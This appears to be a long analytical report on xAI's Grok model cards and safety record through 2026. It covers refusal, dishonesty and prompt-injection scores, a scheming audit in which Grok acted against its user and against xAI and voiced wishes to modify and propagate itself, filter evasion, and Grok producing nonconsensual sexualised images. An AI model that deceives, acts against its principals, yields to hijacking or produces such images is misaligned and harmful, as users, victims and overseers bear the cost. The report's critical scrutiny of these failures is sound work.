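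Grok 4.5's release date is uncertain by only a day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, while PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) said the public would get the model on 9 July, after a beta test. Grok 4.6's date is firmer, since SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) appeared on the date given in xAI's model card.

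On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". It is unclear whether xAI kept that promise for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7.

### Scores from one card to the next

xAI kept changing its tests, so few of its scores form a series that readers can follow from 2025 to 2026. In this table "new test" marks a score that readers can't compare with those above it, and a dash means that xAI reported nothing. Where a model can answer with or without reasoning first, the score is for the reasoning version.

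| Model | Harmful requests answered | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | MASK dishonesty rate | VCT | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0% (English only) | 14% | 2% | 43% | 60% | 87% | 79% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0% (English only) | 17% | 26.9% | 71.9% | 28.7% | 72% | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% (English only) | 8% | 0% | 47% | 54.5% | 85.2% | 81.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7% | 14% | 5% | 49% | 61% | 87% | 84% |
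| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 30% | 33% | 27% (new test) | 54% | 91% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.1% (new test) | – | – | 0.67% (new test) | 65.5% | 90.9% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93% | – | – | 1.9% | 67.4% | 90% | 90.1% |

The words "English only" come from the Grok 4.1 card, where xAI admitted an error in its earlier cards. xAI had described its refusal test as covering six languages, but those cards gave results only for the English prompts. When xAI ran the whole test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests. The near-perfect score in the Grok 4 card covered only the English prompts. xAI deserves some credit for disclosing the error unprompted.

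For Grok 4.5, xAI wrote a harder refusal test that includes requests with well-hidden intent. This addresses one of the main criticisms of the Grok 4 card, whose test used only requests from people who plainly wanted to commit a crime.

In August 2025, xAI broke its own 50% limit on the MASK dishonesty rate within a week of setting it. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that people would use it for programming and not as a general assistant, though the card also notes that customers could use it for ordinary chat. xAI suspected that the high rate came partly from its safety training, which had taught the model to answer everything except requests with clear intent to commit prohibited acts.

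Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper relative of Grok 4, was under the limit when it reasoned before answering but over it, at 63%, when it didn't. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a short instruction to answer truthfully cut these rates to 21% and 54%, respectively. xAI left this instruction out of its own system prompt and advised developers to add one if truthfulness mattered to them. The later Grok 4.1 was under the limit by one percentage point.

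The later fall to below 1% is weak evidence that Grok became more honest. From Grok 4.5 on, xAI used a version of the test, "MASK-Rectified", that ignores false statements when the model is obviously playing a role. There is a case for this, since playing a role isn't lying. But many MASK questions work by giving the model a role, such as the zoo's marketing assistant, so the new rule may exclude much of what the test was designed to detect.

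xAI stopped reporting some tests after bad results. Grok 4 scored 0.36 out of 1 for political bias. Grok 4 Fast did worse, scoring 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without, even though its card said xAI had added safeguards to improve the model's political objectivity. xAI left the test out of the next two cards, reported a different political bias test for Grok 4.5 (a "bias rate" of 20.4%), and dropped that one for Grok 4.6.

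The tests for models that use tools followed the same pattern. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, twice Grok 4's rate. On AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack a model through the material it reads, a third of the attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI reported neither test for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6, which it sells mainly as agents for coding and office work. Hijacking matters for such agents because they read code and email written by strangers. xAI may have stopped reporting the tests for better reasons than embarrassment, such as wanting harder tests, but it gave no reason.

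### The fullest card was also a late one

The Grok 4.20 card is the best safety report xAI has published. Unlike the Grok 4 card, it covers scheming against developers. xAI adapted Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in invented situations and record bad behaviour. xAI also let outside evaluators test an early version for deception and scheming, but didn't name them or give their results.

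The audit had mixed results. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. It encouraged users' delusions less often than either earlier model. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributed this to the model following instructions better, which may also explain the bad AgentHarm score.

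xAI also reported that when it asked Grok what it would do without any duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. A chatbot's answer to such a question is poor evidence of what it would really do. Still, a company that cared only about appearances would have left it out.

The later cards contain no such audit.

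### Two versions of the Grok 4.5 card

xAI changed the purpose of its cards with Grok 4.5. In the first version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, it wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities. Most of its 22 pages compare Grok with competitors at coding, office work and search. About eight pages cover safety.

Those pages are still broader in some ways than the Grok 4 card. They include xAI's first published scores on conversations about self-harm, where Grok 4.5 failed to refuse or to direct the user to help in 0.5% of cases. They also cover refusals about radiological and nuclear weapons (97.9% correct), child safety (no harmful answers), and a large set of jailbreaks, which succeeded 0.73% of the time. An internal hacking test, HackerBench, measures how often the model helps with requests it should refuse and how often it refuses legitimate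 security work.

The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, has 28 pages. xAI added another coding test and tests of electrical engineering, 3D modelling and computer-aided design. All of Grok's own safety scores stayed the same, but three changes affect how readers should interpret them.

First, xAI corrected an unfair comparison on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. It had tested Grok 4.5 without safeguards and got 80.4%, but gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0% because that model refused the tasks. The revision uses Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 78.1%, and adds two rival models that scored higher than Grok 4.5.

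Second, xAI wrote in July's first version that it had scored the multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge with the safeguards on. In the revision, it wrote that it had run the biology and chemistry tests without them, unless otherwise stated. The scores didn't change, so the original description was presumably a mistake. The mistake was serious because a score of 90.9% would be much more worrying if the safeguards had been on.

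Finally, xAI relabelled the HackerBench failures. The first version put "harmful compliance" at 7.8% for Grok 4.5, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Opus 4.8. The revision labels the same figures "harmful/dual-use compliance", which includes requests that a legitimate security researcher might make, so the competitors' results look less alarming.

The revision also introduced a new error. The scores for one search test are identical to those for an unrelated database test, and in the next card xAI returned to the original figure for Grok 4.5. These mistakes suggest that xAI published before anyone had checked the document properly, not that it meant to deceive anyone. The same thing happened in August. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on time, but five days later xAI corrected results on HackerBench, self-harm, honesty and one of the two tests it abbreviates as "LAB".

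### Biology, and the threshold nobody can find

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4 on VCT, the virology test, yet xAI described both as below its safety threshold and as offering "limited actionable uplift" to people who already have training. Small differences between VCT scores mean little, since xAI reports Grok 4's score as 60% in one card and 55% in another. But Grok 4.6 scored about three times as high as the average expert virologist.

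xAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that its safety framework "defines the capability thresholds". The framework in force at the time contains no such numbers. The one before it had a limit on how many restricted questions a model answered, which is a limit on behaviour and not on knowledge. So outsiders have no way to check the claim. It also concerns people with training, while the UK AI Security Institute's worry about Grok 4 had been that it might help a non-expert.

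The safeguards are easier to assess because xAI published error rates for its weapons filters for the first time with Grok 4.1. The filters missed 3% of restricted biology questions and no restricted chemistry questions, within the framework's limit of 5%. When xAI added text designed to fool the filters, they missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. Grok 4.1 therefore met the limit only if the limit doesn't cover such attacks, and xAI had never specified whether it does.

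The best outside evidence is from LatchBio, a company that makes software for analysing biological data. Its test includes 46 dangerous tasks that look like ordinary research, with the hazard hidden in data files or behind false labels. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the test's routine tasks. No other model LatchBio tested got above 50% on both. In xAI's own test, Grok 4.6 had refused 100% of the dangerous biology questions. The results probably differ because a dangerous question is easier to recognise than a hazard hidden in a data file.

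Grok 4.6 was ahead of its rivals but still failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised tasks. That is a large improvement on July 2025, when Grok 4 helped an anonymous tester who barely disguised their requests. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's reasoning, not filters.

LatchBio also noticed that the last version of Grok 4.6 it tested was much better than earlier versions with the same name. xAI had evidently improved the model within three weeks of launch. This is good for safety, but even a model card published on release day may soon be out of date.

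xAI wrote that it considers the risk of refusing legitimate biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Few people would rank a frustrated researcher alongside a successful bioterrorist, though xAI was thinking partly of a health service that detects an outbreak too late.

### The "safety upgrades" in Grok 4.7

xAI announced on 21 September 2026 that Grok 4.7 had "an entirely new safeguard stack". It did not describe the new safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, relayed the company's claim that the model had set records on two safety tests.

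xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a biology score of 62.4% on LatchBio's test, slightly above the 62.1% that Grok 4.6 averaged on the combined measure of refusals and routine work. If the two figures measure the same thing, the new safeguards made almost no difference in biology. On HackerBench, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests, compared with 6.9% for Grok 4.6, but xAI had moved to a new version of the test. The improvement may be real, but readers can't tell how much of it is due to the new questions.

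xAI also began giving selected cybersecurity partners access to Grok 4.7's attacking skills for defence research. This is a sensible arrangement that lets the company restrict those skills for everyone else.

A model card would be particularly useful for Grok 4.7. The model uses a new and larger base model, so xAI's knowledge tests of Grok 4.6 don't establish what Grok 4.7 can do. The announcement gives no scores for hazardous knowledge or honesty.

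### What the law now requires

No law required xAI to publish a safety report when it released Grok 3 and Grok 4. California began requiring such reports in January 2026 under Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, describing the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

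Under the Act, making a model available to others mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A beta for invited testers would probably qualify for this exception, but it is harder to argue that a "beta" the company sells to any subscriber does.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. For models already on the market by then, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

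A voluntary code of practice shows companies how to comply. Of its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, xAI signed only the last. xAI must still meet the law's other duties, but it has to show its compliance in some other way. Under the safety chapter, a developer sends its full model report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. California's law therefore matters more for the documents in the table.

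### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI rewrote its safety framework for each law. It finished the first rewrite, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, days before the California Act took effect, and stated that it complied with the Act. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI that nobody is supervising, or an AI escaping its developer's or user's control.

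Much of the rest came from the August version, including the numerical limits and the statement that a model's benefits might outweigh a bad test result. The new version added a review of a model's catastrophic risks, such as evading oversight, before xAI used the model extensively inside the company.

xAI made bigger changes in the June 2026 framework. It took the vocabulary and the four risk areas from the EU code: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It now called its evaluations "a precondition for release" and wrote that it would release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. It removed the sentence about benefits outweighing test results. xAI also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and incident reports to the authorities wherever the law requires them, whereas in December it had written only that it "may" notify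 them.

But xAI also removed both numerical limits and the names of all its tests. The new framework mentions "risk tiers" without describing them. Although its procedures are firmer, an outsider who reads it alongside a model card can no longer tell whether a model passed, whereas in December a reader could see that a dishonesty rate of 49% was just under the limit.

xAI's view of hacking changed too. In December it still argued that its models were weaker than a human professional and that ordinary refusals were enough. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its protections. The scores support the change, since Grok 4.20 had solved 53% of Cybench's hacking challenges and Grok 4 only 43%.

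### Whether xAI broke the new rules

Grok 4.20 is the clearest candidate for a breach of the California Act. If xAI made it generally available in February 2026 and it counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company had to publish a report that day but did not do so until weeks later. xAI could argue that the February version was for evaluation, or that it had published the required information elsewhere.

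Those replies would be weaker for Grok 4.5. xAI called it the "initial release" of a new family, and the card lists it as available to every user of Cursor, a popular coding tool. The six-day delay is minor, but the Act has no grace period. The card's content may also fall short, because xAI lists safety results without naming its framework or stating whether outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI does better on both points, citing the framework and mentioning outside tests of hacking ability.

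If xAI really published nothing for Grok 4.7 beyond its announcement, that would be the most serious case of the three.

These breaches are possible but unproven. No regulator appears to have publicly accused xAI of publishing a safety report late, and a maximum fine of $1 million would be small for a company of its size.

### How much time the missing Grok 4 report could have saved

If xAI had held Grok 4 back until the card was ready, customers would have waited 42 days longer for the model.

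This is an upper limit on how long waiting for that card would have delayed the launch. It assumes that xAI finished the card on the date it bears and would have worked no faster with a launch depending on it, though it very likely would have worked faster. If Hendrycks was right that xAI had already run dangerous-capability evaluations, much of what remained was writing and checking. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 followed only six days after Grok 4's and reused most of its tests, which suggests that the tests take days once a company has set them up. A realistic delay for Grok 4 would therefore have been between one and six weeks, and probably nearer one if the tests were done.

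Even a six-week delay would have been modest by the standards of 2025. Grok 4 came out 142 days after Grok 3, so the full delay would have lengthened that gap by about 30%. In the December framework, xAI dates the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024, so a 42-day wait would have added roughly a seventh to a ten-month project. The wait would also have been awkward for the schedule, because Musk's team promised at the Grok 4 launch to release a coding model in August and another new product in September, as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

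By 2026, the same 42-day delay would have hurt xAI much more. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after that, so a delayed model would have been due for replacement before it went on sale.

Yet xAI published a same-day card for Grok 4.6 during that sprint, as it had for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI stated that it had tested a nearly finished version of the model before release. Testing can overlap with the last stage of training, so a company that plans for this may lose no time. The comparison makes xAI look a little better than it should, because the first card is the hardest to produce and some of the later ones needed corrections.

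The 42 days also leave out the time needed to act on the results. Grok 4 went on sale with safeguards that failed against simple requests, and xAI was still repairing them after it published the card. Waiting until they worked would have delayed the release by more than seven weeks, to the end of August at the earliest. Any time xAI saved came mostly from selling the model before its safeguards were ready, and only a little from not writing the report.

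## Costs that followed: sexualised images, legal action and departures

xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1 on the day of release, 17 November 2025. Six weeks later Grok was at the centre of a worse scandal than the Hitler replies, because X had given all its users a tool for editing photographs of real people. The card reported no tests of image editing, so publishing it on time did nothing to prevent what followed.

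### What the tool allowed

In late December, X users found they could tag Grok under somebody else's photo and ask it to put the person in a bikini or other revealing clothing. Grok posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread, whether or not the person had agreed. Newswav, which carried The Independent's report, dates the editing feature to 29 December.

Grok had been fulfilling such requests for months by then. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in the Washington Post, mentions a June post about it that got more than 27 million views. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator told the reporters that it complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" a person. That is one worker's estimate, but it suggests that the December tool mostly made an existing fault available to far more people.

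X usually detects child abuse images by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal ones, but this method can't recognise a picture that Grok has just made. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a developer can also scan each image for a child and make the model behave more cautiously. He added that this slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*). Weak safeguards therefore saved xAI computing power and time on every request.

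### How many images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and The New York Times (2026). CNN reported an earlier count by the nonprofit AI Forensics.

| Counted by | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Random sample of over 20,000 images | 53% of images of people showed minimal clothing; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
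| The New York Times | Nine days | Conservative estimate from 4.4 million images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised; about 23,000 of these seemed to show children |

The two large totals come to roughly 8,000 and 11,000 sexualised images an hour. Bloomberg reported a separate 24-hour count of about 6,700 an hour, so the rough scale is fairly certain.

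The figure of 23,000 for children is less certain. CCDH's sample sizes, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, imply that it is based on about 100 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages would add to the uncertainty. AI Forensics found a lower rate, with 30 images of young or very young women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes in its sample, but it covered a different week and used a different definition.

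Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* relays CCDH's caution that it did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented. The trend may have started with adult performers, so some of the images are probably ones they made of themselves. The evidence therefore does not support calling all three million nonconsensual.

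Musk said in mid-January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement is compatible with most of these counts, which include people in swimwear. It is harder to reconcile with another AI Forensics analysis, published a week earlier. Of about 800 items recovered from Grok's separate website and app, almost a tenth appeared to be sexual material involving very young people.

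### Restrictions that came in stages

On 9 January X stopped Grok's public account from making images for people who did not pay. They could still make images with the "Edit image" button on X and in the standalone app. Critics complained that xAI was now charging for the abuse.

On 14 January X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app afterwards, and the promised block on creating them applied only where the images were illegal. Reuters reported on 3 February that nine of its reporters in the US and Britain had tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and colleagues. They found that Grok kept sexualising people in private use, even when they warned it that the subjects had not consented (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized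 Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*).

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts were deleted. By 19 March xAI had limited image generation on its own site and app to paying users, but Wired still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women there in June.

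xAI's early communication was poor. It answered journalists with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", while newspapers quoted an apology from Grok itself. As Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, a user had asked the chatbot to write that apology, and the company had acknowledged nothing.

Indonesia blocked Grok from 10 January to 1 February, Malaysia from 11 to 23 January and the Philippines from 16 to 21 January. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after the company added protections or promised to remove certain tools. The blocks apparently led to concessions faster than most of the investigations that followed.

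### Findings and allegations

Most of the legal claims against xAI and X remain unproven. The clearest official finding is from Canada, where the privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Finding or allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Announced an investigation | Allegation |
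| 16 January | California's attorney general | Ordered xAI to stop | Allegation |
| 23 January | 35 US attorneys general | Demanded changes | Allegation |
| Late January | European Commission | Opened an investigation | Allegation |
| 3 February | French authorities | Searched X's Paris offices | Allegation |
| February | British and Irish data protection regulators | Opened investigations | Allegation |
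| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner | Reported on an investigation | Finding |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued | Allegation |
| 1 December | New Mexico | Sued, naming Musk personally | Allegation |

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes xAI's practices as violations of the state's civil laws, but only a court can decide whether they are. A week later, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, attorneys general from 35 states and territories asked xAI how it would make Grok incapable of producing such sexualised images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content. The signatories included the attorneys general of Republican states such as Utah and Kansas, so this was more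 than a partisan quarrel with Musk.

According to *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026), the US federal government largely did not intervene. France took the strongest action. Its prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms and added sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial to the case. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend.

The European case was still undecided on 3 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X's three annual risk reports, which European law requires, never assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely related to it, so X should have assessed it. X may dispute that reading, and the Commission's decision could settle the point for other platforms too. In Britain,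 Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

Individuals have also sued, including three teenagers from Tennessee, the British MP Jess Asato, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. The city of Baltimore brought a consumer-protection case in March.

### The state suits of late 2026

Virginia's complaint is the most directly relevant to whether the company gained from neglecting safety. The state's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia also accuses the defendants of misleading the public in January about how far they had restricted Grok.

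Virginia's claim about Grok's system prompt is easy to check because the prompt is published. Jones says it included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The claims about motive are harder to test. Both Virginia and Oregon drew heavily on news investigations, so their suits don't independently confirm those reports.

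New Mexico's suit makes narrower factual claims. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that it also rests on consumer-protection law. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, some of them children, and that Musk and the company ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists X, SpaceX and three other Musk companies among the defendants. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the state's announcement gave no dates for the warnings. The dates matter because a warning from before December 2025 would be much more damaging.

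The company gave its fullest reply to Virginia and Oregon. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", "whether real or AI-generated", and said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that the company had sued one of its users in July, accusing them of turning ordinary photographs into child abuse material.

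Users who made illegal images are responsible for them, but that doesn't explain why Grok fulfilled plainly worded requests, or why Reuters could still get such images after the announced fix.

### A safety team of two or three

According to two of Siddiqui and colleagues' sources, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team worked on major harms such as cyberweapons. Separate staff policed X, and they struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. They had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images.

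The Post spoke to more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees and obtained documents, including a waiver for staff to agree to work with sexual and disturbing material. It verified the instructions for Ani, the jealous companion, which had circulated unconfirmed since July 2025. Former staff said Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. Musk and xAI did not respond to the paper's questions.

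CNN's reporting is consistent with this account of Musk's role. A source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. Around the time of that meeting, three safety staff announced they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, who had spoken to the LessWrong tester in July; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the model's training; and Alex Chen, who led work on its personality and behaviour. The timing suggests the departures may be connected to the dispute, but none of the three is on record in these reports as giving Musk or safety as a reason for leaving.

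After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. This is a better sign than a press statement, and it also suggests that the old team was too small.

### Devin Kim's suit

The most specific inside account comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had dismissed him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, Kim says he had warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

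Kim blames Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor. He says Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored those instructions and abruptly dismissed him just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on safety. This account of Musk differs from those in the Post and on CNN. Both could be accurate if Musk wanted tests for weapons knowledge but disliked limits on sexual content. He may have seen these as separate issues, even though a safety team might handle them together.

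The alleged breaches of law matter to the case because California gives stronger protection to employees who report suspected illegality than to those who merely think their employer is careless. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's report, lists consumer protection, unfair business practices, internet regulation and weapons law among the areas Kim cites.

xAI and SpaceX had no immediate comment. Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market flotation, when a settlement might have looked most attractive to the company. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety had named him its president. Hendrycks, who directs that nonprofit, had defended xAI's testing in July 2025 as its adviser. The appointment gives Kim some credibility among people who know xAI, but it doesn't establish why the company dismissed him. In October a former xAI engineer, presumably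 Kim, took similar claims to the New York City Council, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports.

### The co-founders leave

All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. The known reasons for some of the departures have little to do with safety. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Ba announced their departures on consecutive days in February without stating a grievance. Igor Babuschkin, who had explained Grok's censored prompt in February 2025, left that August to start a venture firm. He said it would support AI safety research, among other things, but this was not a complaint about xAI.

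At least eleven engineers also announced their departures in the week that Wu and Ba left, shortly after SpaceX said it was buying the company. Musk said the changes were meant to organise xAI better. But *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports a former employee's claim that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

People who leave a company before it goes public often hold its shares and have good reason to be polite about it, so the lack of public complaints is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Still, a merger, illness and offers elsewhere explain many of the departures, and it would be wrong to attribute the loss of eleven founders to neglect of safety.

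### What it has cost so far

No regulator appears to have fined xAI or X over Grok's images by early December 2026, and no settlement of the main cases seems to be public. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in late 2025 for breaching its online-content rules, including with deceptive blue checkmarks, and X is challenging the fine with the US government's support (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Some people mistake this fine for a penalty over Grok's images.

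The fine is still useful for comparison. It equals about $137 million, or 0.7% of the $20 billion price that Cook and Chan give for xAI's data centre in Mississippi. A second fine of the same size would be about 0.05% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it took the company over in February.

The state suits could cost very little or a great deal, depending partly on how courts count violations. New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted only the dozens of images the state describes, the total would be under half a million dollars. Virginia is seeking $2,500 per violation, with the number to be proved at trial; 80,000 violations would come to 1% of the data centre's price. But a court might count every misled customer, and both states also want the companies to give up profits. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide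 annual turnover, so its undecided case is the largest identifiable risk.

xAI lost little in markets. The longest national block lasted about three weeks, and Grok gained users elsewhere. Its average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, and it rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps into the top ten. Siddiqui and colleagues treat this as a sign that Musk's push had worked. Downloads aren't revenue, and curiosity about a scandal can fade, but the figures do show that the outrage did not immediately drive users away. French prosecutors even suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report from March that Vergnolle cites. That is an unproven suspicion.

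### What a safety report could have changed

Safeguards mattered most in preventing the images. Grok needed to refuse to edit strangers' photos, and a document describing the risk would have protected nobody while the tool kept complying. Managers at X had already heard the warnings. If the accounts in the Post are right, the company knew enough to act and chose to release the tool.

If xAI had published a test showing that Grok fulfilled 90% of requests to undress people, regulators and app stores could have objected before X offered the tool to everyone. A typical AI model card might not have included such a test, because model cards concentrate on weapons, hacking and deception. X's annual risk reports, which were legally required in Europe, were a more natural place for it.

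Outsiders can use published dangerous-capability evaluations to check Kim's concern about weapons, which they can't judge from pictures on X. xAI first published such results in August 2025, and by Kim's account he lost his job the following month.

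## How Grok ranked against rival models, from Grok 3 to Grok 4.7

Grok came closest to being the world's best AI model in July 2025, in the weeks after xAI released Grok 4. Later versions were better, but rivals improved faster, and by the summer of 2026 each new Grok only matched the level a competitor had reached six or seven months earlier. Grok's rank depends a good deal on the test, and Musk and xAI usually quoted those on which Grok did well.

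### The measures

No single test captures how capable a model is, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), giving more weight to those that best separate strong models from weak ones. Its scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

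The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) concentrates on office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company replaces tests as models master them, so readers can't compare scores from different versions of the index.

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. Humanity's Last Exam, which Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped create, is a set of very hard expert-written questions in many subjects. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which is much easier for people than for models.

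METR measures the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on the time a skilled person would need. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. The conversion is crude and may have changed since, but it gives some idea of what a gap on the index means in practice.

### The gap in months

The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores as of 1 September 2026 to show when a rival first reached each Grok model's score. The scores don't include Grok 4.1, or Grok 4.7, which came out too late.

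| Grok model | Released | ECI score | Best rival that day | First rival to reach Grok's score | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (updated version) | 12 December 2024 | 130.8 | o1-mini, 136.6 | o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 3.0 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 139.1 | o1, 142.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 2.8 |
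| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.3 (beta) | 17 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 6.9 |
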